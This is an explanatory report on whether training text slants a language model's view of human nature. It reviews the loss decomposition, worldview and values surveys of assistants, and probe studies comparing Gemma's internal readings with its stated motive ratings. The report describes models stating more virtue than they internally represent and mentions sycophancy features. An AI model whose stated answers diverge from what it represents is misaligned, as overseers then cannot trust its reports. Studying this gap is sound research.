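# How training data shapes a language model's picture of humanity, and whether capability corrects it

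## What is a model's picture of humanity, and what could shape or correct it?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the document and predicting again. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large language models. Almost everything these models encode about human beings, from how often strangers hurt each other to why a friend might refuse a favour, comes from text that people wrote. That text is an unrepresentative record of human life, because reporters cover murders and leave out uneventful afternoons, and most people who ever lived left no writing at all.

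There are two broad views on whether a model keeps the slant of its training text. One is that it inherits whatever slant its sources had. The other is that a good enough predictor must infer what produced the text, including the writers' habits, and so ends up with a more accurate picture than most of its sources contained. Much of the disagreement depends on what "picture" means and on what quantity training minimises.

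### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a very large collection of books, news articles, computer code, forum threads and other documents. The training program checks which token came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. A base model is one that has been through pretraining but not post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions as if the text were an exam paper.

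*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why developers start with a text predictor, even though few want one for its own sake. Predicting text accurately requires much more than grammar. Continuing the worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, requires a procedure for multiplication. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants for himself. In the finished story, David writes a lukewarm reference. It is hard to see how a model could continue such a story well without encoding something about what each character wants and what Linda does not know.

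Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that continues text prediction on selected documents, such as stories in which AI systems behave admirably. In post-training, developers use example answers, ratings from humans or other AI systems, and reinforcement learning (which makes high-scoring outputs more likely). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers fine-tune models during post-training, and researchers do it to test how much a small amount of text can change a finished model.

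### What counts as a picture of people

A model's picture of people is what it encodes, predicts and says about how humans behave and why. This definition combines what a model can work out, what it says by default and how it acts, and these can differ. If a user describes a field experiment on lost wallets in detail and asks for a forecast, the model may work out a good estimate of how many finders return the money. If the subject comes up in passing, the same model may say that most people would keep the cash. If a company puts it in charge of a lost-property desk, it may treat every claimant as honest.

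A questionnaire given to an assistant measures what it says by default, and is weak evidence about what it represents internally or how it will act. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that a system's direct answers have no necessary relationship to the biases in its underlying representations. Inferring that a model will act on what it works out is no safer. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* defends the view that a model absorbs human norms by learning to predict text full of promises, accusations and excuses, and that post-training selects among these norms. But the essay also concedes that a model's ability to portray good people doesn't make it good, since an actor can play saints and villains equally well.

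Researchers can also study a model's representations, the patterns of internal activity by which it encodes a word, person, motive or fact. To look for a representation of hostility, a researcher runs the model on passages already sorted into hostile and friendly, records the internal activity as long lists of numbers, and fits a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to separate the two groups. If the probe also sorts passages that the researcher held back, the activity carries information that distinguishes hostile passages from friendly ones. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity and checking whether its output changes. Marks and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which Templeton and colleagues found internal features for sycophancy, secrecy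 and sarcasm. The features were strongly active on pretraining passages in which humans show those traits, and injecting them into the model's activity made the assistant show the traits too.

A persona is a character that a model has learned to write as, such as the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues favour the view that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, drawn from real and fictional humans and machines, and that post-training selects one and refines it. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". The researchers are unsure how complete this account is. But if it is even roughly right, a model's default descriptions of people are those its usual persona would give, and the same model may describe strangers quite differently when it is continuing a crime novel.

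### Two hypotheses about slanted text

An imprint is a lasting effect of particular training text on a model's representations, statements or conduct. Resnik quotes an earlier use of the word by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who wrote in 2017 that collections of text contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". The imprint hypothesis is that a model inherits the slant of its training text, and Resnik makes one of the bluntest arguments for it. Developers judge a language model by how closely it matches the distribution of human writing. To match it well, a model has to capture much of what produces that writing, including stereotypes as well as grammar.

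Resnik uses the word "nurse" to distinguish three kinds of association. Working in healthcare is part of what the word means. That a nurse is likely to wear blue at work just happens to be true. It is also true that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but most people think it would be wrong to use this to guess which guest at a party is the nurse. In text, all three appear as words that occur together, and Resnik holds that a model that learns only from co-occurrence has no basis for telling them apart. He also doesn't expect post-training to remove the problem. The usual procedure pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer, but it also penalises straying far from the pretrained model, because a model that strays too far can produce gibberish that scores well.

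Writers also slant text by what they leave out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard example that "people murder" is a likelier phrase in text than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. They studied image captions, which seldom mention how many objects there are or which one is on the left. By their estimate, only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a vast web collection, described a spatial relation. In the models they tested, more data and more parameters did not supply the missing skills, but captions from annotators who were told to include such details did help. These models connect images with text, and counting objects is very different from understanding motives, so the result applies to a model's picture of people only by analogy.

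The claim about nurses may be too strong. Dictionaries, labour statistics and a large literature on stereotyping are also text, and their authors use "nurse" in ways that separate its meaning from the sex of most nurses. Resnik grants that a model can describe the difference when asked, but he denies that the description reveals anything about the model's representations. Researchers can use probes and steering to investigate whether it does.

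The correction hypothesis starts from the same training task but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It holds that a better predictor must model the world behind the text, including why authors write as they do, and that doing so corrects for their slant. The main argument comes from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a post about how intelligent a text predictor might become. Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a program that predicts it has to factor, which is far harder. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper would require anticipating results that the scientists only had to record. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general idea that text is a shadow of the processes that caused it, and that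 learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

Those processes include editors choosing stories, diarists recording their days and people showing off. A model that encodes how editors choose stories can predict both the newspaper and the editor's complaint to a friend that nothing happened all week. It would get the complaint wrong if it treated the headlines as a complete record of the week's events.

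None of this guarantees that a given model acquires the ability its task calls for. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that the post establishes only that the training task is prediction, which leaves open what the trained model is like. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same point in a friendlier way. It argues that if an AI is described as a next-token predictor, a human described at the same level is a predictor of the next sense datum, and that at levels where this description does not fit the human, it does not fit the AI either. The training task therefore shows neither that a model is shallow nor that it has understood the people who wrote its training text.

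### Predicting people without resembling them

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a model that learns from millions of people, some of them cruel, need not become a sort of average of them. Its example is an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar, each as an individual. She does not become drunk by learning this, and being drunk would make her predictions worse, since she might lose track of whether she was predicting Alice or Carol. Training for prediction builds the machinery for predicting many people, which differs from the machinery for being one of them.

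The argument applies to admirable people as much as to drunks, and Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with the admirable ones. They think a model trained only on kind remarks would produce kind remarks without being kind. Marks and colleagues accept part of this. They warn against attributing beliefs and goals to the underlying model, but think it sensible to attribute them to the assistant persona, much as readers attribute motives to Linda and David. They point to evidence that models use the same internal representations for the assistant as for other characters. They leave open whether anything with its own aims lies behind the persona.

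Learning to predict a misanthrope perfectly teaches a model something true about misanthropes, but doesn't by itself give it a low view of humanity. Authors with a slanted view of people could still influence the model if it defaults to their voice when the prompt doesn't specify one.

### What training minimises

The quantity that pretraining reduces is the loss. Write p for the probabilities with which tokens really follow a given context in the text, and q for the probabilities that the model assigns. Whenever token x comes next, the model incurs a cost of −log q(x), which is small if it gave x a high probability and large if it did not. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a model that gives even odds to two outcomes pays exactly one bit. Since −log q(x) equals −log p(x) plus log(p(x)/q(x)), the average cost splits in two:

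expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the average of −log p(x), and it measures how unpredictable the next token is even for someone who has the right probabilities. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the text's distribution to the model's, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over tokens as they occur in the text. It is the extra loss from using q when p is correct, and it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call it excess entropy. They add that, without consulting humans, one cannot tell how much of the loss on a single word is excess and how much comes from the inherent unpredictability of language.

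Training changes q but not p, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. This minimum depends only on the dataset, as Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The world enters the formula only through its effects on the text. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026) made use of the closeness of p and q in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*. They needed a sample resembling the pretraining text of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, so they had the model generate one from an empty prompt. They also prove that a sufficiently expressive model can come as close to its text as one likes, but this does not establish that training gets it there.

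An example with invented numbers shows what the formula means for a picture of people. In a collection of passages about strangers, each passage reaches a point where the next word settles whether the stranger does something harmful. News reports make up 90% of the passages, and the stranger does something harmful in 60% of those reports. Diary entries make up the other 10%, and the stranger does something harmful in 5% of those entries. In the world outside the collection, the true rate is 2%.

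| Predictor | Chance of harm given in news | Chance of harm given in diaries | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model that ignores context | 54.5% | 54.5% | 0.994 bits |
| Strong model that uses context | 60% | 5% | 0.902 bits |
| Predictor that always gives the true rate | 2% | 2% | 3.09 bits |

The weak model cannot tell a news report from a diary, so its best prediction is the overall average, 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5%. The strong model can tell them apart, so it predicts 60% in the news and 5% in the diaries, and its loss falls to the entropy of the text, where the KL term is zero. This brings it much closer to the truth in the diaries but slightly further from it in the news. A predictor that gives the true rate everywhere predicts the text far worse than either model, because the true rate for strangers differs from the rate in news reports. If the strong model cannot see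 which kind of passage it is in, its best prediction goes back to 54.5%.

Cagnetta and colleagues offer some reason to expect the move from the weak model to the strong one. In their theory, a model trained on more data can use a longer stretch of earlier text, and the theory's predictions matched the learning curves of models they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. A longer usable context makes it easier to identify the kind of document the text comes from.

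A model could learn the 2% rate only from other text. Suppose we replace 1% of the collection with records from a crime survey that samples encounters at random and finds harm in 2% of them. The weak model's answer drops only from 54.5% to 54.0%. The strong model answers 2% whenever it recognises a survey record. It might also learn that surveys sample encounters at random while newspapers select which ones to report, and then infer the true rate where no survey gives it. But training pushes it to learn this relation only if doing so helps predict some text, such as an argument between a criminologist and an editor. Even then, the model should still answer 60% inside a news report.

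Real news is more lopsided than the invented news. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie and colleagues, compared American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of deaths from the fifteen causes counted but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of it. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. The three outlets differ in politics but were skewed in much the same way, so adding more newspapers to the collection would not have averaged out the slant. But the mortality statistics used to expose the slant are also published text, and so is the article.

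### What each hypothesis predicts as models improve

Capability is how well a model predicts text and performs tasks, and researchers usually track it by the model's size, training compute, or generation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed tracking prediction loss instead. On the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models with losses below 0.8 have shown striking new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. But these losses are for code rather than text about people, and OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering the loss. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The loss formula supports this objection, because a model could bring its KL term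 to zero by perfectly predicting a collection of falsehoods.

If the imprint hypothesis is right, more capable models should fit the slant of their text more closely. However large they become, their errors about people should keep following what authors overreport and leave out. Two models trained on differently slanted text should still differ in their pictures of people as both improve, and the effects of changing the pretraining text should still be detectable after post-training. In the invented example, a model asked how often strangers do harm, with no hint of the kind of document wanted, should give an answer much closer to 54.5% than to 2%.

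The correction hypothesis predicts that as models become more capable, their answers to the same question will move closer to 2%, provided the training collection contains enough information to infer that figure. Errors should shrink even when most sources share them. A small amount of accurate text should influence a strong model more than a weak one, and slanted text should increasingly affect only the model's imitations of slanted authors. Models trained on different text should also represent people in increasingly similar ways, at least where their sources describe the same world.

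Some observations fit both hypotheses, so they can't help us choose between them. Under either hypothesis, we would expect a strong model to write a lurid crime report on request. We would also expect it to recite a published homicide rate, which it may simply have memorised. A better test is to ask questions on which most of the training text is wrong and the model has to combine sources to find the right answer. The result may also differ between the three senses of a picture. Capability could correct what a model can work out while the text still influences its default answers or its conduct. Newer assistants usually differ from older ones in post-training as well as in capability, so either could explain a better answer from a newer assistant. Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing base models of different sizes, or by keeping post-training the same while changing the pretraining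 text.

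## What do current models say people and the world are like?

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight assistants from six companies two questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's outlook on life. The assistants were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google), Grok 4.3 (xAI), DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) and Qwen3 235B (Alibaba). The researchers sent each question separately, so that no model could see its earlier answers, and ran each questionnaire ten times per model.

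### A less safe and less purposeful world

The first questionnaire, the Primals Inventory, covers very general beliefs about the world. It has 18 statements, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring". Respondents pick one of six phrases, from "strongly disagree" (0 points) to "strongly agree" (5 points), with the scoring reversed for negative statements. The instructions tell them to describe the actual world, not the one they wish for. The human comparison uses earlier answers from 5,171 adults. The table's range runs from one standard deviation below the human mean to one above it.

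| Scale | Items | What a high score means | Human mean | Human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 15 | The world is a good place overall | 3.35 | 2.62–4.08 |
| Safe | 6 | It is safe and cooperative, not dangerous and cut-throat | 2.88 | 1.97–3.79 |
| Enticing | 7 | It is abundant and worth exploring, not dull | 3.83 | 3.06–4.60 |
| Alive | 5 | It is animate and has purposes, and is not mechanical and indifferent | 3.01 | 1.86–4.16 |

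As a group, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales. The gap was largest for Alive and smallest for Enticing, and the models differed from one another less than people do. The four results are not independent, because the Good scale includes every Safe and Enticing item and two from Alive.

The low Alive score is the least worrying. To score high, a respondent has to agree that "The universe needs me for something important" and that everything happens on purpose. Many cheerful people with a scientific outlook would disagree with both. The inventory also contains little about people as such. The closest item is about whether the world is cut-throat and competitive or cooperative.

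The human mean also can't be treated as the truth. The 5,171 adults were a self-selected, mostly American sample, and many of them probably learned how dangerous the world is from the same crime-heavy news that models train on. If a model scores below them on Safe, it may be underestimating how safe the world is or they may be overestimating it, and the inventory has no correct answers to check against. The correction hypothesis predicts that better models will move towards the facts, which may differ from average opinion.

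Claude Opus 5 came close to the human mean on Good, Safe and Enticing, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano scored lowest on Good and Safe. This is only weak evidence that greater capability makes a model's description of the world more positive, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the other frontier model in the group, did not stand out, and the assistants also differ in post-training.

### One model before and after post-training

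Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the inventory to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to find where the gap comes from. The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and just below it on Enticing. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on Good, Safe and Alive, which put it below the human range and near the eight assistants. The two versions did not differ on Enticing.

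The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in all sorts of requests may come to represent the world as less safe and less good. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Removing the internal direction behind refusals from three smaller models moved their survey answers on religion, values and hope closer to people's. If the suggestion is right, the darker default comes from training models to anticipate harm, not from pretraining text.

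However, this comparison covers only one pair of models. The significance tests compare repeated runs of the same two versions of Llama, so they show that these two differ, but not how often post-training has this effect. The comparison also cannot isolate which part of Meta's post-training was responsible.

The base model's score is also hard to interpret. Its answers varied more from run to run, and some of its likeness to people could be noise. A respondent who picked phrases at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which is inside the human range for Safe and Alive, slightly below it for Good and further below it for Enticing. The base model's results were fairly close to that pattern. Another possible explanation is that documents containing survey questions usually contain survey-takers' answers, so the base model may have predicted how such people respond, while the post-trained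 version answered as the assistant. In that case, post-training changed whose opinion the model gives, but perhaps not what it encodes about the world.

### What the models agree on about human nature

The second questionnaire has 42 multiple-choice questions based on a scheme by the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera. Together they offer 119 positions on human nature, morality, knowledge, society and the cosmos. The questionnaire has no human norms, so it can only compare models with one another.

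All eight models attributed human behaviour to both biology and environment, and to both rational and irrational motives. They favoured cooperation over competition, and described people as equal and interdependent, political and economic systems as unjust, and life as fundamentally worthwhile. That last answer makes "bleak" too simple a word for the models' outlook, though Lopez-Sola and colleagues use it based on the Primals scores. When asked which moral inclinations are innate, the models could choose good, evil or both. At least some included evil, since a prompt the researchers tried later made that choice less common.

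The models split on whether morality has a source beyond humanity, whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge, whether mechanisms give the best explanations, and whether prayer or ritual can change anything. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B put the group's interests before the individual's.

The models were unanimous in every run on 53 of the 119 positions. This figure somewhat overstates their agreement. It includes positions that every model rejected, so a unanimous answer to a two-option question counts twice. Also, hardly any assistant would pick some of the options, such as that people with different values "are to be punished or changed".

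The researchers then put a one-sentence identity in front of each question. Telling the models that they were AI agents or philosophers had no effect on the Primals scores. Telling them that they were tax accountants, or tax accountants who help clients evade taxes, had small effects. With the tax-evasion identity, they rated the world as less good and less safe but more alive. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer with that identity.) The identities changed answers to the worldview survey more. Models answering as philosophers leaned towards a spiritual reality, and those answering as accountants leaned towards hierarchical authority. With either accountant identity, models put human interests above those of other living things. Answers given with the tax-evasion identity differed most from the defaults, notably on moral and social questions.

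Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that primal beliefs behave more like stable dispositions, whereas worldview answers depend on the role. This may overstate how stable the Primals scores are, because being an accountant implies very little about whether the world is beautiful or dull. Stronger interventions did change the scores. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and "boundless care" raised Safe and Alive, and a 60-message conversation between two copies of the same model raised all four scales.

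### Whose values the answers match

A larger body of work uses surveys of values, with items such as whether men have more right to a job than women when work is scarce. The answers show what respondents approve of, not how they think most people behave. They are therefore only indirect evidence of a model's picture of people, though they do show whose outlook the model takes as its default.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues compared the answers that GPT models from 2023 gave to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The resemblance fell steeply as a nation's cultural distance from the United States increased (a correlation of −0.70). They also asked GPT how an average person would complete the sentence "I am…". GPT described this average person as Westerners tend to describe themselves, mostly by personal characteristics, whereas people in many other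 societies name family ties and social roles.

In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 newer models. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), the models were often more secular, and more sympathetic to environmental causes and civil rights, than the average respondent in every country surveyed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further this way than Sweden. Only Talkie, which was trained entirely on text from before 1931, fell outside the tolerant, self-expressive half of the survey's cultural map.

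Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey. If a question has R possible answers, a model's similarity to a person on that question is

similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a step on a five-point question. Richer and better-educated people were closer to the models than poorer and less-educated ones, and Muslims were further away than any other social group in the study. Reweighting each country's sample to the same social make-up barely changed the differences between countries.

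Atari and colleagues thought the most likely cause was the training text, since educated Westerners wrote so much of it. One of the European results doesn't fit this explanation well. People who spend the most time online were closer than average to the models, but so were those who spend the least, and they can't have written much of the web.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and that prompting in Chinese made only a slight difference. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, found that four models' answers clustered more by the language of the question than by model. Both findings can be true, because language can affect answers more than the choice of model does and still leave every model closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

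Later GPT versions evidently encoded more about other people's values than their default answers showed. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which naming a country in the prompt brought these models' answers closer to that country's values for 71–81% of countries.

### What an answer can and cannot show

Small changes in wording can change a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that some older models answered differently depending on whether "God" was capitalised or "organisation" was spelt with a z. The Primals scores were much less sensitive to wording. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 items, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.99. This result also makes it less likely that the models were repeating answers to a questionnaire they had seen in training. That concern led Wightman and colleagues to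 avoid the World Values Survey.

Forced choice is a harder problem. One question in the worldview survey is about how people treat each other in everyday life. The options are that people generally get what they deserve, that exploitation and mistreatment are the norm, or that there is no pattern. None of these fits the view that most people behave decently most of the time. Researchers disagree about how such formats affect models' answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites one group that found answers became more random after it corrected for the order and labels of the options, another that found cultural leanings grew stronger without fixed options, and a third that found fairly consistent answers either way.

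Open-ended answers are also hard to interpret, because the question can prompt a particular reply. Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026) describes an informal experiment with 14 models, in which 35 of 41 substantive answers shared the theme that humans put group loyalty, social approval or a preferred story before truth. An assistant asked to criticize humanity will do so, and this criticism is common in popular psychology. *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Wan, 2025) also found that telling a model how many other participants had agreed with it could strengthen or weaken its stated attitudes.

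A model's answers can also look similar to people's because the model is cautious. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the time and often chose the midpoint of the scale when it did answer. It had the highest similarity score of the ten models, but that is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a midpoint is never very far from anyone's answer.

When eight models agree, their answers are not independent evidence, because the models share much of their pretraining text, their developers use similar post-training, and some models learned partly from the outputs of others. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore avoid treating them as a random sample. The models may agree for any of these reasons, or because they have all correctly inferred the same fact about the world.

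A model's answer to a questionnaire does not necessarily show what it believes. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behaviour. By that standard, a questionnaire answer is evidence of a belief only if it predicts something besides more questionnaire answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing ten models' scores on a values questionnaire with their choices in dilemmas drawn from 3,000 Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. The correlation was only about 0.3, compared with about 0.4 for the 47 people who did both tasks, so the weak correlation is partly due to questionnaires and not only to models. Choosing an option in a written dilemma is also very different from acting, because the models were advising strangers on Reddit and had nothing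 to carry out afterwards.

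## Does a model represent people in the way it describes them?

People often suspect whistleblowers of mixed motives. Language models attribute such motives to them less, and the models' ratings alone can't show why. A model may hardly encode bad motives, or it may encode them but leave them out of its answer. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tried to separate these explanations by measuring a model's internal activity and its answer at the same point in the same prompt.

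### The whistleblower story

The story comes from a study of human judgment by Brotzeller and colleagues. Readers imagine being hospital physicians. Their colleague Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for services nobody provided. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and, depending on the version, tells nobody, the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers then rate their agreement with 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

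Wu and Shi gave the story to Gemma 4 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and to four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). For each version, each model answered as 200 simulated Germans who were similar to the human respondents in age, gender and student status. The human ratings came from two groups, of 125 and 742 people. The table gives each model's rating minus the human rating, in points, for the versions in which Dr Bauer reports the fraud.

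| Motive | Example: Dr Bauer wanted to… | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | do the right thing | −0.08 (compliance), +0.60 (authorities), +1.36 (newspaper) | within 0.4 (compliance, authorities), +0.47 to +1.21 (newspaper) |
| Concern for others | help others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 |
| Self-interest | gain an advantage | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 |
| Intent to harm | harm others | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 |

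*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) had already reported this pattern in five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. People saw about as much concern for others in Dr Bauer when he reported the fraud as when he kept quiet. All five models saw more of it when he reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Yet the models broadly matched people's ranking of his moral character across the four versions, so comparing verdicts alone would have missed the difference.

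The same kinds of assistant that rate the world as less safe than people do are more trusting than people about this stranger. But when Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him below the average human rating on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. Because Dr Bauer is fictional, he has no true motive to check the ratings against, so the models may be too trusting, or people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers.

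### Measuring the activity and the answer together

To train their probes, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, with some help from a language model. In one event, Tom tells the landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Only the last sentence, which gives his reason, differs between versions: he believes that people should respect rules, worries about a dog left alone all day, hopes to move into the larger flat upstairs, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. A probe therefore cannot identify the motive from the event. Extra versions explicitly rule out a wish to harm, which helps to check that the probe does not just react to hostile words. Three volunteers judged the motives in these texts, and their answers matched the intended motives 98% of the time.

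The researchers trained one probe per motive on Gemma's internal activity. They put each text, and later the whistleblower story, into a survey prompt that ends just before the model would write a digit from 1 to 6. At that position they recorded the activity after every third of the model's 48 layers, which are its successive steps of computation. They kept only the layers where the probe detected the motive in events it had not been trained on, and where its score hardly changed when the story added that Dr Bauer acted "on a Tuesday afternoon". The internal reading is the average score over these layers.

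The stated rating comes from the same position. Instead of letting the model write a digit, Wu and Shi took the probability p(k) that it assigned to each digit k, rescaled the six probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the average:

stated rating = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 6·p(6)

Probe scores and survey ratings have different units, so the researchers used the 70 events to convert both to a common scale:

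position = (value for Dr Bauer − average for opposite texts) / (average for motive texts − average for opposite texts)

They treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. In an invented example, Gemma gives the statements about harm an average rating of 4 for texts that state a wish to harm and 1.5 for texts that state duty. If it gives 2 for Dr Bauer, his stated position is (2 − 1.5)/(4 − 1.5) = 0.2. The same calculation with probe scores gives the internal position. If the stated position is lower than the internal one, the model reports less of the motive than the probe finds, and if it is higher, the model reports more.

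### Little malice inside, extra virtue in the answer

Wu and Shi decided in advance to test this on the versions in which Dr Bauer tells the compliance department or the authorities. To calculate the intervals, they resampled the 70 events with replacement 10,000 times, refitting the probes each time.

| Motive | Whom Dr Bauer told | Internal | Stated | Stated minus internal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
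| Self-interest | Compliance | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) |
| Intent to harm | Compliance | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Intent to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 (−0.15 to 0.06) |
| Duty | Compliance | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) |
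| Concern for others | Compliance | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) |

Gemma's stated ratings and the internal readings did not differ significantly for self-interest or intent to harm. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma reports little malice because it represents little. The stated ratings were clearly higher than the internal readings for duty and concern for others. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty above that of characters explicitly described as acting from duty. His duty rating exceeded the internal reading only when he reported the fraud. When he kept quiet, it was 0.37 below the internal reading.

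The probe for harm can detect malice in this story, which makes a low internal reading more informative. When the researchers added that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading for harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. Giving him only a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the stated rating by 0.20. The probe for self-interest did worse on a similar test. Making the two doctors rivals for a position raised the stated rating for self-interest by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. Either the probe misses self-interest that the story only implies, or the model's answer draws on something other than what the probe measures. Both possibilities weaken the finding that Gemma represents little self-interest.

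The result for intent to harm is also less certain than it looks. Both estimates lie at the bottom of their intervals, so nearly every refit on resampled events gave a higher value than the fit to the original data. This suggests that resampling pushed the estimates upwards, and that a small amount of suppression is more likely than the intervals imply. A difference of 0.12 to 0.15 corresponds to roughly 0.3 or 0.4 points on the six-point scale, which could explain part of Gemma's shortfall against people, though probably not all of it.

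The common scale also matches the internal and stated readings only at 0 and 1, so they can differ in between, just as two thermometers that agree at freezing and boiling point can disagree at other temperatures. Some of the apparent surplus of virtue could arise in this way. This can't easily explain the duty ratings above 1, however, because the internal readings stayed below 1. The readings for harm also agreed fairly well in the middle of the scale. When Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, the internal reading was 0.53 and the stated reading was 0.46.

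### What the model volunteers

Asking respondents to rate malice on a scale suggests the idea to them. Brotzeller and colleagues had also asked 201 people to explain, in their own words, the behaviour of an insurance employee whose colleagues gave customers misleading advice. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times per version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted all the answers by motive without knowing which came from people.

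People mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of answers, depending on the version. Gemma did so in 0 to 1%. When the story said that Stephan had a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55 and 93%. An equally long sentence about Stephan moving an armchair left it at 0 to 7%, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise. The human respondents didn't read the grudge version, so we don't know whether Gemma reacted to it more strongly than people would.

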